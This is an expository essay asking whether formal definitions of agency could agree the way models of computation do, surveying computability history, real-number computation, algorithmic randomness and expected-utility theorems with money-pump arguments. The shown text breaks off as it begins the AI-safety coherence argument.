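# Whether formal definitions of agency agree in the way that models of computation do

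## The question and the terms it needs

An agent is something that acts on its surroundings in pursuit of a goal, and agency is the capacity to do so. Economists, biologists, philosophers, engineers and computer scientists all use some version of the idea. Several of these fields have produced formal definitions, which are mathematical conditions that separate agents from other things or describe how an agent chooses. They developed these definitions for different purposes, without trying to make them match. Economists wanted a theory of consistent choice, control engineers wanted machines that hold a temperature or a course, and artificial intelligence researchers wanted a standard for measuring learning programs.

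In the mid-1930s, the logicians Alonzo Church and Alan Turing each proposed an exact replacement for the informal notion of a calculation that a person could carry out by rote. The proposals looked very different, but they defined the same set of mathematical functions, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997). The question for agency is whether independently proposed definitions of "agent" also give the same answers when applied to the same systems.

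Ordinary usage gives little reason to expect formal definitions of agency to agree. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, describe a split between authors who count even thermostats and guided torpedoes as agents and authors who hold that a thermostat only behaves like one. They see the same split in current disputes over large language models. *Pattern, Persist! Algorithmic Information Conservation and the Thermodynamics of Agency* (2026) opens by observing that a language model that uses software tools and a cell that swims along a chemical gradient are now both called agents, though the fields that use the word share no definition of it. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, prefer not to look for a canonical definition and instead place agents in a space of several dimensions, including planning and autonomy. Still, the notion of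 a rote calculation was also informal before 1936, so loose usage does not settle whether the formal definitions converge.

Much of the interest comes from AI safety. In *My research agenda in agent foundations*, Alex Altair, an independent researcher, hopes for a mathematical definition of agency that would do for agents what the Church–Turing thesis did for computing. The thesis is that Church's and Turing's set contains every function a person could calculate by rote. Altair hopes a comparable definition of agency would let researchers work out how agents may act and how to build them safely. In the later *Agent foundations*, Altair argues that a good definition might also free theorists from constantly checking against real machines.

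### Systems, policies, environments and utility functions

A system is anything that takes inputs and gives outputs over time, whether or not it is an agent. The environment is whatever receives those outputs and returns the next inputs. The history is all the inputs and outputs so far. A policy is the rule, possibly random, that gives the system's next output from the history. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, write a policy as a probability for each possible output given the history. A policy is deterministic if, for every history, one output has probability 1.

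The literature often calls anything in the system's position an "agent". Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define an agent as any function from histories to actions, and their examples include a program that prints the digits of a fixed number and a human pushing buttons on a keyboard. They add that the same set-up, with the names changed, describes the controller and the plant (the machinery under control) in control theory. This usage defines an agent only by its role in a loop, so a test for agency has to be narrower.

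A simple heater controller shows how the terms fit together. At each step, its input is "cold" or "warm" and its output is "on" or "off". If it reacts only to the current input, it has exactly four deterministic policies. The table adds a random policy that errs with probability 0.2, the same rate as the mouse in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024), which goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8.

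| Policy | Output when cold | Output when warm |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking | on | off |
| Reversed | off | on |
| Always on | on | on |
| Always off | off | off |
| Noisy | on with probability 0.8 | on with probability 0.2 |

The number of possible policies grows quickly once a device has memory. If the heater's output can also depend on earlier inputs, there are 64 deterministic policies over two steps and 16,384 over three. Orseau and colleagues ran their experiments on a simulated grid where a device chooses among four moves based on what lies in front of it and its last move. There are 24 such situations, so there are 4 to the power of 24 deterministic policies, or more than a hundred trillion.

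A policy also covers inputs that never arrive. In a room that is always cold, the tracking device and the always-on device leave identical records, although they would behave differently on the first warm day. The difference between a policy and a record matters because researchers start from different evidence. McGregor and colleagues assume that the observer knows the whole policy, meaning how the system would respond to any sequence of inputs. Orseau and colleagues judge a system from one observed history.

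The remaining basic term is the utility function, which assigns higher numbers to preferred outcomes or histories. Suppose the heater's utility function gives 1 for each step on which the device heats a cold room or leaves a warm one alone, and 0 for any other step. Suppose also that the room is cold on half the steps, at random, whatever the device does. Then the expected utility per step is 1 for the tracking policy, 0.8 for the noisy one, 0.5 for each of the two constant policies and 0 for the reversed one. If the room is always cold, always-on also scores 1. Under a utility function that gives 1 for every step with the heater on, always-on ranks first in both rooms. The ranking therefore depends on the environment and the utility function, neither of which appears in the policy table.

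### Agreement in extension

The extension of a definition is the set of things it applies to. Two definitions agree in extension when these sets are the same, even if the definitions differ in meaning. For example, Church's and Turing's theses concern the same class of functions of positive integers, but only Turing's is about computing machines.

The heater allows a miniature case. Write c for the probability that the device turns the heater on when the room is cold, and w for the same probability when it is warm. Consider three candidate definitions of a "responsive" device:

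- its output depends on the room, so that c and w differ;
- it turns the heater on more often in the cold, so that c is greater than w;
- its expected utility per step, under the utility function that favours heating only a cold room, is above ½, the score of any device that ignores the room.

Requiring only that a policy depend on the room admits the tracking, noisy and reversed policies. Requiring that c exceed w excludes the reversed policy, and so does the utility requirement. When the room is cold half the time, these last two requirements agree on every policy that reacts only to the current input, including those not in the table, because expected utility is ½c + ½(1 − w), which exceeds ½ exactly when c exceeds w. The two definitions therefore have the same extension, although only one mentions utility. A proof that two accounts of agency converge would be a much larger result of this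 kind.

The agreement also depends on how often the room is cold. If it is cold on nine steps out of ten, expected utility becomes 0.9c + 0.1(1 − w), and the always-on device scores 0.9. The device now passes the utility requirement with a threshold of ½, though c still does not exceed w.

Two definitions of agency might agree on everything that exists and still disagree about a machine built next year. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008) distinguishes a definition with no actual counterexamples from one with no possible counterexamples. "The first President of the United States" fits only George Washington, but someone else could have held the office first. The theorems about computability cover all functions on the positive integers, so the fair comparison is with agreement over all possible systems. Safety researchers also need this stronger kind of agreement,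 since many of the systems that worry them do not exist yet.

### Ideal accounts and criteria

In a footnote to *My research agenda in agent foundations*, Altair separates researchers who study what an ideal agent should do from those who try to characterise which systems are agents. An ideal account is a theory of how a perfect agent would act, and a criterion is a test of whether, or to what degree, a system is an agent.

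An ideal account does not by itself separate agents from non-agents. Given the half-cold room and a utility function that favours heating only a cold room, the best policy under such an account is the tracking policy. This does not settle whether the always-on device is a poor agent or not an agent at all. The gap does no harm in economics textbooks because, as *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) observes, it is already clear there which entities choose. It becomes a problem when someone wants to know whether an unfamiliar machine is an agent.

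We also cannot reserve the word "agent" for systems that meet the ideal. AIXI, a theoretical learner that Marcus Hutter devised, is optimal in the sense that no other agent has higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments with AIXI's own weights. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) states this guarantee and notes that AIXI is not computable. No computer program would therefore be an agent if the word required AIXI's exact behaviour. The ideal also leaves out the agent's own computation, since the best policy, as *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) summarises it, maximises expected reward regardless of how much the agent computes.

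McGregor and colleagues set out a standard way to turn an ideal into a criterion. One chooses a formal theory of rationality, fills in its parameters, such as particular beliefs and goals, and checks whether the system's effects on its environment are roughly the decisions that the theory prescribes. If they are, the system is an "as-if" agent relative to that theory and those parameters. McGregor and colleagues stay neutral on whether a "true" agent must meet further conditions. The result depends on what counts as "roughly" and on how freely one may choose the parameters, so two researchers with the same ideal could disagree about whether many machines are agents. Computability needed no such procedure, because "a Turing machine can compute it" is already a condition that a function meets or fails.

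### The five accounts

Expected utility theory, which comes from economics and decision theory, describes an ideal agent that picks the option with the highest expected utility, meaning the average utility of the option's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The theory of universal agents centres on AIXI, an ideal learner that assigns a weight to every computable environment and gives larger weights to those that a short program can describe. AIXI takes the actions with the highest expected reward under those weights.

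Under the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, a system counts as an agent when treating it as a rational chooser with beliefs and desires is a useful way to predict what it does. Orseau and colleagues use this idea to calculate the probability that a system is an agent. MacDermott and colleagues use it to define maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), a score for how much better than chance a goal predicts the system's choices. Kenton and colleagues instead define an agent causally, as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world in a different way.

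Control theory and the closely related field of cybernetics focus mainly on regulators, which are systems that keep some quantity near a target despite disturbances. On this account, an agent is a system that adjusts its behaviour to achieve an objective. Control theory belongs partly to each type, since engineers use it both to design the best controller for a task and to describe what a given controller does.

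The criteria apply to different kinds of object. Orseau and colleagues judge a history, while Kenton and colleagues and MacDermott and colleagues judge variables in a causal model, a diagram of which quantities influence which. The answers also differ in form, since Kenton and colleagues give a yes or a no, while a score like MEG determines which things count as agents only after someone has chosen a cut-off.

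An observer also makes choices before judging whether a system is an agent. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) call these choices a reference frame and list four: where the boundary of the system lies, which causal variables to use, what counts as meaningfully pursuing a goal, and which changes in behaviour count as adapting. When two accounts disagree about a thermostat, the first thing to check is whether they use the same boundary for it.

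### The systems to compare

Eight systems serve as test cases. Orseau and colleagues take a falling stone, a thermostat and a game-playing computer from Dennett. Kenton and colleagues supply a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe, and a trained policy that no longer learns. A broken thermostat whose output never changes comes from Abel and colleagues. The last two, a bacterium and a language model, represent the two ends of current usage that *Pattern, Persist! Algorithmic Information Conservation and the Thermodynamics of Agency* places side by side.

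| System | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Falling stone | the forces on it | its path |
| Rock blocking a pipe | the pressure of the water | staying where it is |
| Thermostat | room temperature | heater on or off |
| Jammed thermostat | room temperature | the same setting every time |
| Bacterium | chemicals in its surroundings | swimming movements |
| Game-playing network | a position on the board | a move |
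| Trained policy that no longer learns | observations | actions, by a fixed rule |
| Language model | the text so far | the next piece of text |

Several of these cases are similar. The thermostat and the jammed thermostat correspond to the tracking policy and a constant policy in the heater table. The game-playing network is AlphaGo's policy network, which can play Go at a high level without searching ahead through possible moves. Its weights do not change during a game, so it overlaps with the trained policy that no longer learns. The trained policy is listed separately because an observer can draw the boundary around the policy alone or around the policy and the training that produced it.

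Language models raise a boundary problem of their own. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) distinguishes between a model that maps a prompt to a response and retains nothing, and a larger program that runs such a model in a loop with tools and a stored memory. People call both "the AI", but an account of agency could reasonably classify them differently.

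## How definitions of computability came to agree, and where they still differ

Before Church and Turing, logicians had an exact definition that seemed to cover calculation by rote, but it turned out to be too narrow. In 1923 Thoralf Skolem described a way of defining functions by recursion, in which one rule gives the value at 0 and another gives each later value from the one before it. For addition, the first rule is x + 0 = x and the second is x + (y + 1) = (x + y) + 1. Kurt Gödel made the idea exact in 1931. The definition starts with zero, the function that adds one, and the functions that return one of their inputs unchanged, and builds others by feeding one function into another or by recursion. Logicians now call the results the primitive recursive functions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Recursive Functions* (2020), they include virtually every function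 on the natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on) that ordinary mathematics studies.

The counterexample came from the mathematician David Hilbert and his collaborators at Göttingen. Repeated addition gives multiplication, repeated multiplication gives exponentiation, and the sequence goes on without end. One can therefore define a function that takes the position in the sequence as one of its inputs. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *History of the Ackermann and Péter functions* recounts, Hilbert described such a function in a lecture of 1925, and Wilhelm Ackermann published a proof in 1928 that it is not primitive recursive. Rózsa Péter gave a simpler example in 1935:

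- P(0, y) = y + 1
- P(x + 1, 0) = P(x, 1)
- P(x + 1, y + 1) = P(x, P(x + 1, y))

A person with enough time could work out any value of P by applying its rules mechanically. Each use of the rules either lowers the first input, or keeps it the same and lowers the second, so the calculation has to end. But the values grow very fast. P(1, 3) is 5, P(2, 3) is 9 and P(3, 3) is 61, while P(4, 3) is 2^(2^65536) − 3. Ackermann used this kind of growth to prove that his function is not primitive recursive. It eventually exceeds every primitive recursive function, so if it were one, it would have to exceed itself.

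### The definitions of 1934 to 1936

In the spring of 1934 Gödel lectured at Princeton and proposed a wider class, the general recursive functions, building on a suggestion from the French logician Jacques Herbrand. A function is general recursive if a finite list of equations determines its values using only two rules of calculation. The calculator may put a number in place of a variable, and may replace an expression with its value once that value has been worked out. Péter's three equations define a function of this kind, as do all primitive recursive definitions.

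Church was also at Princeton, working with his students Stephen Kleene and Barkley Rosser on the lambda calculus, a notation for functions in which calculating means repeatedly substituting one expression into another. Numbers are written as expressions too. Early in 1934 Church proposed that the functions definable in this notation are exactly the calculable ones. Gödel called the idea "thoroughly unsatisfactory", as Church later told Kleene in a letter, and suggested looking instead for axioms that state the accepted properties of calculation. Gödel recalled that in 1934 he was also not convinced that his own definition, general recursion, covered every possible kind of recursion.

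Church and Kleene proved in 1936 that the lambda calculus and general recursion define the same functions. Turing had meanwhile defined a machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape, one square at a time, by following a finite table of instructions. He learned of Church's proposal while preparing his paper for publication and quickly proved that his machines compute the same functions. In October 1936 Emil Post submitted a paper with nearly the same analysis, which he had reached independently of Turing. Post imagined a worker on an endless row of boxes who can check whether the present box has a mark, mark it, erase the mark, or move one box right or left. When Church reviewed Turing's paper in 1937, he granted that Turing's definition had an advantage over his own because its link with the everyday notion of calculation was immediately evident.

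### How one model imitates another

The sum 2 + 3 shows how such different definitions can agree. Writing s for "add one", the recursive definition gives:

2 + 3 = s(2 + 2) = s(s(2 + 1)) = s(s(s(2 + 0))) = s(s(s(2))) = 5

Post's worker needs the numbers written as rows of marks. Suppose boxes 1 and 2 are marked, box 3 is empty, and boxes 4, 5 and 6 are marked. The worker starts at box 1 with these instructions: move right to the first empty box and mark it, move right to the next empty box, then step back one box and erase the mark there. Filling box 3 makes a row of six marks, and erasing the one in box 6 leaves five. The same instructions add any two numbers.

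An equivalence proof has to show that each model can reproduce everything the other does. To imitate the worker with functions on numbers, one first encodes the boxes as a single number. Gödel had used products of primes for a similar purpose in 1931. Box 1 gets the prime 2, box 2 gets 3, box 3 gets 5 and so on, and the row is encoded as the product of the primes of its marked boxes. The starting row becomes 2 × 3 × 7 × 11 × 13 = 6,006. Marking box 3 multiplies this by 5, which gives 30,030, and erasing the mark in box 6 then divides it by 13, which gives 2,310. The decoded result is the number of prime factors of 2,310, which is five.

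A complete code also has to record where the worker stands and which instruction comes next. A primitive recursive function can then carry out each step as arithmetic, but it can't always carry out the whole run. Primitive recursion repeats a step only a previously defined number of times, and a worker calculating P will run for longer than any such number allows. The imitation therefore includes an open-ended search for the first step at which the worker has stopped. Kleene added just this kind of search to primitive recursion and obtained a class equal to Gödel's, which includes P.

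In the other direction, a machine can store the recursion equations on its tape. It applies Gödel's two rules in every possible order, writing down each new equation, until it reaches one that gives the value of 2 + 3. This requires only comparing and copying symbols.

Once several models of computation agree, showing that a new one agrees with them all takes only two translations, one into any established model and one back. The list of equivalent models grew steadily after 1936 and now includes register machines, which store numbers in numbered locations, and Markov algorithms, which rewrite strings of symbols.

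### The theorem and the thesis

The equivalence proofs show that the models agree with one another. The Church–Turing thesis adds that they agree with the informal notion of what a person can calculate by following rote instructions. A person with enough time and paper can calculate anything a Turing machine can, because the machine's table is itself a set of rote instructions. The converse, that a Turing machine can calculate anything such a person can, does not follow from the equivalence of the definitions, because they could all leave out the same functions. The logician Georg Kreisel raised this objection in 1965, asking "what excludes the case of a systematic error?"

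Definitions can agree with each other and still leave out some computable functions. In the 1930s Péter proved that several forms of recursion more elaborate than primitive recursion, including one that computes each value of a function from all the earlier ones, define only the primitive recursive functions. All of these definitions therefore omit Ackermann's function, which is computable.

Church also argued that a function is recursive if a person can derive each of its values step by step in a system of logic, but he had to assume that every step is recursive. Turing's argument, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes in detail, starts instead with a person doing sums on squared paper. The person knows only finitely many symbols, takes in a limited number of squares at a glance, shifts attention by a limited distance, and changes one symbol at a time. The person's next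 action depends only on the symbols in view and on which of finitely many "states of mind" the person is in.

A finite table can therefore describe the person's whole behaviour. With 100 states of mind, ten symbols (counting the blank) and five squares in view, for example, the table needs 100 × 10^5, or ten million, rows, one for each possible situation. This table is a program for a machine that scans five squares at once, and an ordinary Turing machine can do the same work by scanning them one after another. Anyone who accepts Turing's description of the person must therefore accept the thesis.

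Turing's argument convinced Gödel, who later called the analysis correct "beyond any doubt". Kleene concluded that Gödel accepted Church's thesis only after Turing's version appeared. By then Church and Kleene had published their proof that the lambda calculus matches Gödel's own recursive functions, so agreement between definitions seems to have persuaded him less than a direct account of what calculation involves. In 1972, however, he objected that Turing had treated the mind as static, when the number of its distinguishable states might grow without limit as it develops.

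Later logicians followed Gödel's early suggestion by writing axioms for calculation. Robin Gandy, a student of Turing's, noticed that the argument about a human calculator does not obviously cover machines that work on many symbols at once. In 1980 he stated four axioms for discrete, deterministic devices, including massively parallel ones, and proved that a Turing machine can simulate any device that obeys them. Wilfried Sieg (2008) gave four axioms for human calculation. Nachum Dershowitz and Yuri Gurevich (2008) treated a computation as a sequence of discrete states and proved that, if it starts with only basic arithmetic, it yields only recursive functions. These results are theorems, but each will convince only readers who already accept its axioms as a fair description of calculation.

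### What made the agreement possible

All the definitions apply to the same kind of object, a function on the natural numbers. Equations, lambda expressions and marked boxes are very different, but each yields such functions once someone fixes a way of writing numbers. The comparison also leaves out how a calculation proceeds. The recursive derivation of 2 + 3 and the worker's trip along the boxes share no steps, yet both compute addition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Recursive Functions*, most authors accept the thesis as an account of which functions an algorithm can compute, not of what an algorithm is. The accounts of agency do not start from a shared object.

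The definitions also set no limit on time or paper, which makes it easy for one model to imitate another. Replacing one pencil mark with a multiplication of large numbers is very inefficient, but it does not change which functions a model can compute. If the definitions had limited the number of steps, a function within the limit under one definition could have exceeded it under another.

The informal notion of computation was also unusually clear. In 1936 a "computer" was a person, and many thousands of people did the job. Logicians could see how to calculate Ackermann's function, which is not primitive recursive, so they knew that primitive recursion was too narrow a definition. Researchers can't use a thermostat to test definitions of agency in the same way while people disagree about whether it is an agent. Logicians also needed an exact definition. In 1928 Hilbert and Ackermann had asked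 for a mechanical procedure that would decide whether any given formula of a basic system of logic is provable. Church and Turing both showed in 1936 that no such procedure exists, and to do so they first had to define what counts as a procedure.

Gödel regarded this agreement as exceptional, even within logic. In 1946 he said that computability was the first interesting notion of its kind to receive an "absolute" definition, one that does not depend on the choice of formal system. He contrasted it with provability and definability, which make sense only relative to a particular language.

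### Real numbers and higher types

Turing planned a second paper on computable functions of real numbers but never wrote it. Two later definitions of these functions disagree. In the model of Lenore Blum, Michael Shub and Steve Smale, a machine holds exact real numbers in its registers, does arithmetic on them, and chooses its next instruction by testing whether one number is larger than another. In computable analysis, the machine gets only approximations. The basic idea, as *Computing over the Reals* explains it, is that a function f is computable if an algorithm can turn a good rational approximation of x into a good rational approximation of f(x).

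The Blum–Shub–Smale model and computable analysis disagree about the step function, which is 0 for negative numbers and 1 for everything else. A Blum–Shub–Smale machine computes it with a single comparison, but no algorithm in computable analysis can compute it. If x is exactly 0, the algorithm must at some point output an answer near 1, having read x to only finitely many decimal places. A slightly negative number could agree with x to all those places, and the algorithm would give the same answer for it, although the correct answer is 0. The same reasoning applies to every function with a jump.

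Conversely, the exponential function e^x is computable in computable analysis but not in the Blum–Shub–Smale model. Computable analysis includes it because adding up enough terms of a series gives its value to any accuracy. A Blum–Shub–Smale program performs only finitely many arithmetic operations before it halts, so on each piece of its domain it computes a ratio of two polynomials, and e^x is not such a ratio on any interval. *On the Complexity of Real Functions* notes that the Blum–Shub–Smale model also counts every constant function as computable, even if the constant is a number whose digits no ordinary computer program can produce.

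| Function | Blum–Shub–Smale model | Computable analysis |
|---|---|---|
| x² | computable | computable |
| Step function | computable | not computable |
| Constant function with an uncomputable value | computable | not computable |
| Square root | not computable | computable |
| e^x | not computable | computable |

The disagreement affects what a theorem means. Blum and Smale proved that no machine of their kind can decide which points belong to the Mandelbrot set, an intricate fractal. Vasco Brattka showed that their machines also cannot decide which points lie on or above the curve y = e^x, so the Mandelbrot result may reflect the limits of the model rather than the intricacy of the fractal. *Hypercomputing the Mandelbrot Set?* counts Brattka's result against the model as a natural account of decidable sets in real analysis.

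Changing the definitions can remove some of the differences. *Computing over the Reals* notes that e^x becomes computable in the Blum–Shub–Smale model if a program may approximate its output, and *On the Complexity of Real Functions* proposes a notion that extends both definitions. But a definition designed to cover both lists does not provide the independent agreement that impressed logicians in 1936. The differences arise because real numbers, unlike natural numbers, generally cannot be written out in full, so each model has to stipulate how much of its input a machine can read. Similarly, an observer of agency has to choose a reference frame.

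The problem returns when the inputs are functions. In a 1925 lecture, Hilbert classified functions by type. Numbers have type 0, functions from numbers to numbers have type 1, and type 2 functions take type 1 functions as inputs. A type 1 function has infinitely many values, so a definition must again specify which of these functions are allowed as inputs and how a machine reads them. This choice can determine whether a procedure always stops. Kleene found a branching tree of 0s and 1s, with rules that a program can check, that has infinite paths but none that a program can trace. A procedure that reads a function's values, each 0 or 1, until they leave the tree will always stop if only computable functions are allowed as inputs. If all functions are allowed, it will run forever on some of them. The logicians John Longley and Dag Normann have surveyed several inequivalent notions of computability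 at these higher types.

### Randomness

The theory of random sequences tries to say which infinite sequences of 0s and 1s look like the result of tossing a fair coin forever. There is striking agreement among some of its definitions, but rival definitions differ from them. *Key developments in algorithmic randomness* (Franklin and Porter, 2020) describes three approaches that began from different ideas.

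In 1966 Per Martin-Löf defined a random sequence as one that passes every statistical test of a certain form. A test is a series of ever smaller sets of sequences. A sequence of fair coin flips falls in the first set with probability at most ½, in the second with probability at most ¼, and so on. A program can list the opening stretches that put a sequence into each set. A sequence fails the test if it belongs to all the sets. For example, 000… fails the test whose sets contain the sequences beginning with one zero, two zeros, three zeros and so on.

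Another approach uses compression. A sequence is random if there is a constant c such that, for every n, the shortest program that prints its first n digits is at least n − c digits long. The sequence 000… is not random by this definition, because a program to print a billion zeros need hardly do more than specify the number one billion. (The constant also absorbs the choice of programming language, which changes the length of the shortest program by at most a fixed amount, though this protection turns out to be too weak for measures of intelligence.)

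The remaining approach defines randomness by betting. A gambler bets on each digit in turn at fair odds, and the sequence is random if no strategy of a certain kind makes the gambler's capital grow without limit. The sequence 000… is not random, because a gambler who starts with 1 unit and stakes everything on zero each time has 2^n units after n bets. Leonid Levin and Claus-Peter Schnorr independently proved that Martin-Löf's tests and the compression definition pick out the same sequences. Schnorr proved that the gambling definition does too, provided that the strategies allowed are those for which a program can approximate the gambler's capital from below.

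Schnorr himself objected that a program had to approximate the gambler's capital only from below, and not from above as well. Requiring both leaves fewer strategies, so more sequences count as random, which gives a weaker notion called computable randomness. He also pointed out that winnings might grow too slowly for the gambler ever to notice. Counting only growth at a recognisable rate as success gives a still weaker notion, now called Schnorr randomness.

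Every Martin-Löf random sequence is computably random, and every computably random sequence is Schnorr random, but neither converse is true. André Nies, Frank Stephan and Sebastiaan Terwijn showed that the three notions differ only among sequences that hold enough information to compute a function that eventually exceeds every computable function.

Some researchers treat the agreement between the three original approaches as decisive. *Randomness* (2015) describes a "Martin-Löf–Chaitin thesis" that these definitions capture the true notion of randomness, and reports that people who work on the foundations of the subject consider the problem solved. But Schnorr randomness also has definitions in terms of tests, compression and gambling, so having several equivalent definitions does not single out Martin-Löf's notion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy still describes Martin-Löf's notion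 as the more robust of the two, partly because when a Martin-Löf random sequence is split into two by taking alternate digits, knowing all of one half provably does not help predict the other.

Christopher Porter, the co-author of the survey, rejects the analogy with the Church–Turing thesis. In *On Analogues of the Church–Turing Thesis in Algorithmic Randomness* (2016), he argues that a definition of randomness should be judged by how well it captures a kind of typicality found in classical mathematics, not by whether it captures "the" intuitive idea of randomness. Many classical theorems hold for almost every number, with negligible exceptions. A definition of randomness can make such a theorem exact by identifying numbers for which it is sure to hold. Because different theorems require different conditions, more than one definition can be good by this standard.

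## Agents as maximisers of expected utility

Expected utility theory starts from an agent's preferences, meaning how it ranks the options open to it. A representation theorem shows that any ranking that meets certain conditions, called axioms, matches the expected values of some utility function. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published the best-known one in 1944. The agent need not calculate any utilities, as long as it ranks its options as if it did.

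### The four axioms

The options in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem are lotteries, which give each possible outcome a known probability. A ≻ B means that the agent strictly prefers A to B, A ~ B means that it is indifferent between them, and A ≽ B means that either A ≻ B or A ~ B. The lottery pA + (1 − p)C gives A with probability p and C otherwise, and A and C may themselves be lotteries. In the table, p and q lie strictly between 0 and 1.

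| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The agent prefers one of any two lotteries or is indifferent between them | A ≽ B or B ≽ A |
| Transitivity | Preferences carry over along a chain | If A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C |
| Independence | Mixing two options with the same third one, in the same proportion, keeps their order | If A ≻ B, then pA + (1 − p)C ≻ pB + (1 − p)C for every p and C |
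| Continuity | A large enough chance of the best option beats the middle one, and a small enough chance does not | If A ≻ B ≻ C, then pA + (1 − p)C ≻ B ≻ qA + (1 − q)C for some p and q |

A ranking of lotteries over a finite set of outcomes obeys all four axioms if and only if it orders the lotteries by expected utility for some utility function u. The expected utility of a lottery is Σ pₖu(Oₖ), where pₖ is the probability of outcome Oₖ.

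The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) shows how to find the utilities, using the example of a person who prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. By independence, this person prefers a higher chance of Cardiff in a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam. As that chance rises from 0 to 1, the lottery goes from worse than Bangkok to better than Bangkok. Completeness and continuity ensure that at some chance in between, the person is indifferent between the lottery and Bangkok. Suppose that chance is ¾. If Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff has utility 1, Bangkok must have utility ¾.

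Suppose a lottery offers a 50% chance of Bangkok, 30% of Cardiff and 20% of Amsterdam. Under the axioms, we can replace Bangkok with its equivalent lottery without changing the value of the whole. This leaves a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, with a 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.3 = 0.675 chance of Cardiff. That chance is also the expected utility of the original lottery. Since the person always prefers a higher chance of Cardiff, ranking lotteries by expected utility reproduces their preferences. They therefore prefer a certain trip to Bangkok, which has a utility of 0.75, to this lottery.

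Assigning a utility of 1 to Amsterdam and 5 to Cardiff would give Bangkok 4 and leave every preference the same. The utilities are unique except for the choice of zero point and unit.

### Savage's acts and Jeffrey's propositions

Someone deciding whether to take an umbrella is not given a probability of rain. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage therefore derived both probabilities and utilities from preferences among acts, which assign an outcome to each possible state of the world. If a person would rather win a prize when it rains than when it stays dry, Savage infers that the person considers rain more likely. One axiom requires this preference to stay the same whatever the prize. Another in effect requires events of arbitrarily small probability, which a long series of coin tosses could provide, so that comparisons between events can fix exact probabilities. Savage's counterpart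 to independence is the sure-thing principle, under which the preference between two acts does not depend on states where they have the same outcome.

Savage's theorem yields a unique probability function, and a utility function that is unique apart from its zero point and unit. It requires the agent to rank every possible assignment of outcomes to states, including an act that results in a miserable wet stroll in dry weather.

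The states must also have probabilities that do not depend on the act. Suppose a smoker values a long life at 10, a short life at 0 and the pleasure of smoking at 1. If the states are "long life" and "short life", smoking is better in both, by 11 to 10 and by 1 to 0. But if smokers have a 0.5 chance of a long life and quitters have a 0.8 chance, the expected value of smoking is 6 and that of quitting is 8. To conclude that quitting is better, Savage would have to redescribe the states, perhaps as ways in which the smoker's body might react to tobacco.

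The philosopher Richard Jeffrey avoided this problem by ranking propositions, including propositions about what the agent does. The desirability of a proposition p is an average over the different ways pᵢ in which it could be true:

Des(p) = Σ Des(pᵢ) P(pᵢ | p)

The probabilities are conditional on p, as in the calculation that favoured quitting. The mathematician Ethan Bolker proved the representation theorem for this theory in the 1960s. The main axiom requires that when p and q cannot both be true, "p or q" ranks between them.

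Bolker's theorem determines an agent's beliefs less precisely than Savage's does. For example, an agent might give rain probability 0.6 and desirability −0.4, and dry weather probability 0.4 and desirability 0.6, so that the average desirability is 0. We can multiply each proposition's probability by one plus its desirability, and divide its desirability by the same number. Rain then has probability 0.36 and desirability −0.67, and dry weather has probability 0.64 and desirability 0.375. As long as every desirability is comfortably above −1, the new numbers rank all propositions in the same order, because x/(1 + x) rises with x. The same preferences therefore fit both someone who expects rain and someone who expects a dry day. The probabilities become unique if desirabilities have neither an upper nor a lower limit, or if we add axioms about belief.

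| | Von Neumann–Morgenstern | Savage | Bolker–Jeffrey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects ranked | lotteries | acts | propositions |
| Probabilities | given in advance | derived, unique | derived, not unique |
| Utilities | unique apart from zero and unit | unique apart from zero and unit | less tightly fixed |

All three theorems require a complete and transitive ranking with some form of continuity, and all three produce a probability-weighted average. A ranking that obeys Savage's axioms also obeys von Neumann and Morgenstern's, if we treat each act as a lottery with the derived probabilities. But the three sets of axioms do not pick out the same rankings, because they apply to rankings of different things. The smoker who quits maximises Jeffrey's desirability but breaks Savage's axioms. Redescribing the states can remove this conflict, but the definitions of computability needed no such adjustment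 to agree.

### A money pump

Philosophers often defend the axioms by arguing that breaking them costs money. Johan Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, imagines a job candidate in 1955 with three possible contracts:

- A, a full professorship at $5,000;
- B, an associate professorship at $5,500;
- C, an assistant professorship at $6,000.

The candidate prefers contract A to B and B to C for the prestige, but prefers C to A for the money. The candidate starts with A and pays the dean $20 to exchange it for C, another $20 to exchange C for B, and a final $20 to exchange B for A. The candidate now has the original contract and $60 less, and the dean can repeat the exchanges.

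A candidate who knows the dean's plan can refuse the second exchange. Accepting B would lead to paying for A, at a total cost of $60, and the candidate prefers to keep C, having paid $20.

In Gustafsson's version, even a candidate who plans ahead can lose money. The dean first offers to let the candidate keep A for $20 and end the matter. If the candidate refuses, the dean offers B and, if the candidate refuses that too, C. A candidate who refuses all three offers keeps A for free. At the last stage the candidate would take C over A, so the middle stage is a choice between B and C, and the candidate would take B. The first stage is therefore a choice between B and A minus $20. A candidate who prefers A to B by more than $20 pays, although refusing every offer would have cost nothing.

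Gustafsson also finds money pumps against agents who violate completeness, transitivity or independence, but only something close to a money pump against those who violate continuity. Someone who would pay a penny to remove any risk of death, however tiny, violates continuity, but they get a little safety for the penny, so there is no guaranteed loss.

### The coherence argument

Writers on AI safety have used money pumps to predict how advanced machines will behave. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro put forward an early version in 2007. The argument has two premises:

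1. An agent that we cannot represent as maximising expected utility is liable to follow a strategy that is worse, by its own preferences, than another one available to it.
2. Sufficiently capable artificial agents will not follow such strategies.

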